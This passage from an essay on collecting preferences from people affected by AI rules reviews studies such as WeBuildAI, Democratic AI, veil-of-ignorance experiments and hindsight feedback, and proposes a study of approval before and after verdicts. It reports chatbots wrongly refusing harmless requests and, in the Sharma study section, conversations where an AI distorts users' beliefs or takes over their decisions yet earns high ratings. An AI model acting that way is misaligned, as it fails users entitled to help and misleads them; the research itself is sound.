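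This reply is right about some objections, but the number 35 doesn't show how many. Perhaps 20 of the objectors were nurses, novelists and worried parents whose requests the rule wasn't meant to cover, and the other 15 wanted something dangerous. The 20 resemble Nora, the claimant with evidence that the system had got her case wrong. They can support the rule and still object to how the model applied it. The developer could help them by making refusals more accurate, without giving the other 15 what they asked for. If all 35 wanted something dangerous, the developer should probably keep the rule as it is.

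The developer also has its own interests. It can call a refusal a safety measure when the real reason is to avoid bad publicity, and an approval rate of 96.5% would seem to support it. It can also drop a useful restriction because refusals drive customers away, and the complaints of refused users would seem to justify that. To judge whether the objections are good, somebody has to look at what the 35 people asked for and why the model refused.

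## Ways of collecting preferences from the people affected

Researchers have tried to take more account of the people a system affects when collecting preferences. Some have asked people what they want for themselves as well as for society. Others have let affected people help build a rule, or have waited to ask for preferences until people knew how a rule had treated them.

### The same question about oneself and about the country

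The easiest change is to ask every question twice, once about what people prefer for themselves and once about what they prefer for the whole population. *Beyond Preferences* did this with 51 Americans, who read two constitutions for an AI chatbot in random order. A program had inferred one from raters' choices between replies. The other also drew on raters' written reasons and on people's general statements about how AI should behave. Participants said which constitution they preferred personally and which they preferred for governing AI behaviour for the US population.

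The totals for the two questions were almost the same. The second constitution won by 41 to 10 on the personal question and by 40 to 10 on the national one, where one person favoured neither. Because switches in opposite directions cancel out, anywhere from 1 to 21 people could have answered the two questions differently.

Their reasons changed more than their choices. Seven people mentioned fairness when explaining their personal preference, and 13 did when explaining their preference for the country. Mentions of tone fell from nine to five. These numbers are small, but the second question seems to have made some people think about other users.

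The close agreement is unsurprising, because neither constitution required participants to give anything up. The first was mostly about style, with principles such as giving detailed and well-explained answers. The second added principles against bias and false information, and few people benefit from being misinformed. One participant even justified a personal preference by saying that misinformation was a major problem in the US. To find a gap, researchers would need to test a rule that would disadvantage some respondents. For example, they could ask people who take strong painkillers whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss doses.

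*Beyond Preferences* also compared people's explanations of particular choices with their general statements about how AI should behave. Words about fairness appeared in 0.7% of the explanations raters gave for choosing between two actual replies, and in 11.5% of the general statements, which came from another dataset and were written before people had talked to a model. For words about tone, the figures were 3.6% and 25.5%. Raters have little reason to complain about rudeness when a model is already polite. The comparison is rough because different people wrote the two sets of texts, but a developer who collects only one kind will probably miss concerns that the other would reveal.

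### Letting affected people build the rule

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let people affected by the allocation of donated food help design the algorithm that allocates it. Each participant built a computer model of their views about who should get a donation. The models then voted on each delivery in the participants' place.

Such votes can produce a compromise. Suppose a van of bread could go to a nearby shelter, a distant food bank or a charity that has had nothing for a month. Each model gives two points to its first choice and one to its second.

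| Whose model | Nearby shelter | Distant food bank | Overdue charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer driver's | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The food bank's | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A staff member's | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The overdue charity gets the bread, although only one model put it first.

*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part made the procedure seem fairer. But people who are confident in their own model may still not accept a decision that goes against it. The food bank in the example took part and still got no bread. It may accept this easily because another van will come next week, whereas a claimant whose benefit stops has no series of later decisions to even out the loss.

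A model's votes also continue to reflect the views its owner had when building it. If the food bank changes its view about distance after losing several deliveries, somebody has to update its model. Some methods of building such models choose each question based on earlier answers, which saves time but assumes that people's preferences are stable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which these methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, when a simulated person's preferences changed drastically and each case had many features.

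Public participation also shaped how the United States allocates kidneys for transplant. On 4 December 2014 the country replaced its allocation algorithm after more than a decade of debate and planning. Data & Society's *Governing an Algorithm in the Wild* describes the process as highly transparent and participatory, with simulations of what a new rule would do. Simulations let people react to likely results before they agree to a rule, as San Francisco's officials did with school timetables. But a decade is a long time to wait for a kidney, so many of the patients waiting in 2014 can't have been waiting when the planning began. Developers who release a new AI model every few months would have to consult people much faster.

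### Voting after receiving the payouts

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people voted on rules they had already played under. Groups of four played an online investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Each player privately decided how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule, called a "referee", divided it among the players.

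Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5. The other three have 4 each. Ann contributes all 4, Bill contributes 2 and Cora contributes none. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. The table shows what each player would have at the end of the round, including the coins they kept.

| Rule | Richer player | Ann | Bill | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 9.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
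| Libertarian (in proportion to coins contributed) | 13.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian (in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed) | 9.4 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

With equal shares, Cora, who contributes nothing, ends up with almost twice as much as Ann, who contributes everything. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player ends up with 9.4 coins but would have had 10 if they had contributed none.

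Koster and colleagues wanted a rule that would win votes against all three. They trained neural networks to imitate human players, and made each simulated player more likely to vote for the rule that paid them more relative to their starting coins. They then trained another network to find a rule that maximised these votes. The resulting rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but gave players almost nothing unless they contributed about half of their coins.

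Human players then tried the AI-designed rule for ten rounds and a rival rule for another ten, in random order, and voted on which to use for four more paid rounds. The AI-designed rule got 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. Players knew the referees applying the rules only by a letter, a colour and a symbol, so a dislike of machines could hardly have influenced their votes.

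Unlike people answering a poll about a proposed system, these voters had seen what each rule did to their own earnings and to everyone else's, including any effects the designers had not foreseen. They also voted largely out of self-interest. After the vote, they answered seven questions about the two referees, and the best predictor of someone's vote by far was which referee they thought would leave them better off individually.

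A rule that ignores a minority can leave everybody worse off, as happened with one of the rival rules. Koster and colleagues trained this rule on simulated players who simply tried to maximise their earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid out mainly to the three poorer ones, and the richer player soon stopped contributing. 57.2% of voters preferred the original AI-designed rule. The richer player could resist by withholding coins that the others needed, but a benefit claimant has no comparable way to resist.

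The experiment did not measure whether outvoted players accepted the result. In the closest contest, 793 of 1,744 votes went against the AI-designed rule. Contributions in the last four rounds could have indicated acceptance, since players who resented the chosen rule might have contributed less, but the analysis covered only the rounds before the vote. Players also did not say which rule they favoured before trying them, so it is unknown how many changed their minds.

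### Choosing before knowing one's position

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five studies that put 2,508 participants behind something like Rawls's veil of ignorance. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the task as a group game of harvesting trees, in which some players have dense fields and others sparse ones. An AI assistant can either raise the group's total harvest, mostly by helping in the dense fields, or give priority to the players who are worst off.

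Some participants knew which field they would have when they chose between these principles, and others did not. Those who did not know were more likely to choose helping the worst off, and more often explained their choice in terms of fairness. Later, everyone learned how the assistant would affect them and could choose again, and some had a selfish reason to switch. Those who had first chosen without knowing their field were more likely to keep their principle than those who had known their field from the start.

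This is some of the most direct evidence that the way researchers ask for approval affects whether it lasts. The endorsement gap may be smaller when people endorse a rule while seriously considering that they might lose under it. But the game was a fairly easy test, because the players with dense fields, who lose when the assistant helps the worst off, still have plenty of trees, whereas a mistaken benefit check takes money from people with little to spare. Some participants may also have kept their choice just to be consistent with their earlier answers.

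The researchers told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that results might differ for other uses of AI and in other cultures. A rule for an AI assistant that hands out help is also simpler than most safety rules. Someone behind the veil who is choosing a rule about refusals has to imagine being a nurse with an urgent question, a teenager in distress or the target of a stalker. She can consider only the positions that she or the researcher thinks of, so the veil doesn't protect people nobody mentions, such as travellers who fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin.

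### Feedback once the consequences are known

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a cheap television works with her games console. The chatbot wrongly says yes, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. If she had rated it the next day, after finding out it was wrong, she would have given it a thumbs-down.

In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed a training method for this problem, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A model simulates what would plausibly happen after the user follows the advice. The rater sees this simulated outcome before rating the reply, and the developer trains on that rating. In their tests, this worked better for users than training on immediate ratings. It is also much quicker than waiting for real consequences. However, the simulation can reflect only the information the model has. If the model had no information about the Irish land border,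 it might show the Belfast claimant's payments continuing without a problem.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for real consequences in more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude. A model classified the conversations by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect her values. For example, some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and sent Claude's messages word for word. In all three categories, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

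The ratings were very different in conversations where the harm seemed to have happened. When users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its moral judgements in a way that did not fit their own values, the share of thumbs-up ratings was far below average. Some of them wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me". But when users had adopted false beliefs, such as that a conspiracy was watching them, the share was still above average. Most of these users kept their false beliefs and did not realise anything had gone wrong.

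Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and did not ask the same users twice, so the low ratings do not show that people changed their ratings after acting. The ratings are also low partly because the classifier often recognised a harmful action by the user's expression of regret, and people who express regret will tend to give a thumbs-down. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because it suggests that feedback after the event helps only if people find out that the advice was bad.

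Developers never learn of most consequences. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%, or about 270. The real number is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return to the same conversation and report it. Developers who want hindsight feedback therefore have to ask users for it later.

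### Unheard losers and losers with a veto

A method of collecting preferences can leave out the views of people who lose under a rule, or it can harm everyone else by letting any one of those people block a sound rule. The table compares the five methods on both problems.

| Method | How it could ignore people who lose | How it could give them a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Paired questions | Few respondents expect to be among them | The developer drops every rule that people support less for themselves |
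| Rules built by affected people | Nobody invites them, or the other models outvote theirs | Every group has to agree |
| Votes after payouts | They are a minority | The vote has to be unanimous |
| Choices behind a veil | The description leaves out their position | Unlikely, because nobody yet knows who will lose |
| Hindsight feedback | They leave, or never learn what went wrong | The developer gives their ratings decisive weight |

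Asking people after their cases are decided does not by itself solve the first problem. In the invented benefit system described earlier, the 1,000 eligible claimants could vote 950 to 50 in favour of the system after its decisions. That result would not show that the system wrongly refused 40% of the travellers who came home by road. An individual veto would be no better, because it would bring back officials who made more errors, and anyone they wrongly refused could then veto the officials.

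Better sampling is part of the solution. In the earlier example of a chatbot that refused 50 of its 1,000 users, a random sample of 100 would include only about five of them, too few to learn much from. The developer could instead question all 50 and a random 50 of the others, counting each of the others 19 times when calculating overall support. Overall approval would be the same, but the developer would have a reliable figure for the people refused and all 35 objections to read.

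Another safeguard is to limit how badly even a popular rule may treat any group. Koster and colleagues suggest adding such limits to their method, because majorities can vote for rules that harm minorities. A 10% limit on wrongful refusals in any group would rule out the benefit system until somebody fixed the problem with road travellers. It would not help Joan, the claimant who objected only because she had lost. Somebody still has to decide which groups to check and where to set the limit. As Gabriel argues, people's existing choices cannot settle what an AI system ought to do, because people can be mistaken.

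### A study from approval to verdict

Each of these methods measures part of the endorsement gap. To measure all of it, researchers would have to follow the same people from approval to a real verdict. A well-paid online job with an entrance test would be a more suitable setting than benefits, which nobody should withhold at random. The study could run as follows:

1. **Approval.** Researchers describe how a program or a trained person will mark the test, how often each makes mistakes and what kinds. Participants say whether they approve of each method for other people and for themselves, and in a few specific cases, including one where it wrongly fails somebody. A random group skips these questions.
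2. **Verdict.** A week later, everyone takes the test. The program and the person both mark every paper, and chance decides whose marks count. Chance also sets each participant's pass mark at 60 or 70, so those who score between 60 and 69 pass or fail by luck. Another random group has to wait for its results.
3. **Acceptance.** Participants rate the fairness of their own result, the method of marking and a stranger's identical result. They can appeal for free. They also vote on who should mark a second paid test, with the vote affecting what happens.
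4. **Hindsight.** Independent examiners re-mark every paper. Participants learn whether their result was correct and answer the same questions again. Anyone whom the marker wrongly failed gets the job or the equivalent pay.

This design avoids telling participants that a program made a decision when a person did, or the reverse. To compare the program and the person fairly, researchers would use only papers that both gave the same score. They would tell participants in advance that the pass mark could be 60 or 70, but explain the random draw only at the end. Otherwise people who failed might object to the draw instead of the marking.

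The design allows six comparisons:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Failed or passed, among scores from 60 to 69 | The effect of losing |
| Marked by the program or the person, with the same score | The effect of the machine |
| Wrongly or rightly failed | Whether people recognise errors |
| Own result or a stranger's identical result | The effect of being the person concerned |
| Received a result or still waiting | The effect of the verdict, apart from the passage of time |
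| Asked for approval beforehand or not | Whether stating approval makes people stick to it |

The third comparison is the weakest, because a program may misread certain kinds of people more often, and those people may also differ from everyone else in other ways. The other comparisons rely on randomization or on answers from the same person.

Suppose that approval of marking by the program starts at 70 out of 100, then drops to 52 among people who fail and to 66 among those still waiting for their results. Four of the 18 points lost among those who fail would have disappeared anyway, so failing under the program accounts for 14. If the same calculation for the human marker gives 11, the use of a program accounts for three of the 14 points, and failing itself accounts for most of the other 11. These figures measure approval of the policy, and researchers would report people's ratings of their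 own results separately.

The size of the study depends on which of these effects researchers want to detect. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, failing lowered ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with passing. By the usual formula, about 32 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. To detect whether a machine increases the effect of failing by 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 780 people in each of four groups (passed or failed, program or person), or more than 3,100 in all. If a quarter of participants scored between 60 and 69, around 12,500 would need to take the test, and more if the markers often disagreed. This may be one reason researchers know much more about the effect of losing than about what a machine adds to it.

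Participants would also need to risk losing something that matters to them. Fulay and colleagues asked people about their policy views before and after a decision, and separately about their willingness to abide by it, but the votes were simulated. Putting a $50 job at stake would be an improvement, though losing it would still be far less serious than losing a benefit. For higher stakes, researchers could use existing lotteries, such as those that some oversubscribed schools use to choose between equally qualified applicants. They could ask parents about the admission rule before and after the draw, without taking a place away from anyone.

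An AI developer could run a similar study with its own users by contacting volunteers whose requests the model had refused under a rule they had supported. For harmless requests near the boundary of a rule, it could randomly assign volunteers to a stricter or more lenient version of the model. With the users' permission, reviewers who did not know the users' earlier answers would read the requests and judge whether the rule covered each one. The developer could then separately count the users who objected to a correct refusal and those who objected because the model had misapplied the rule.
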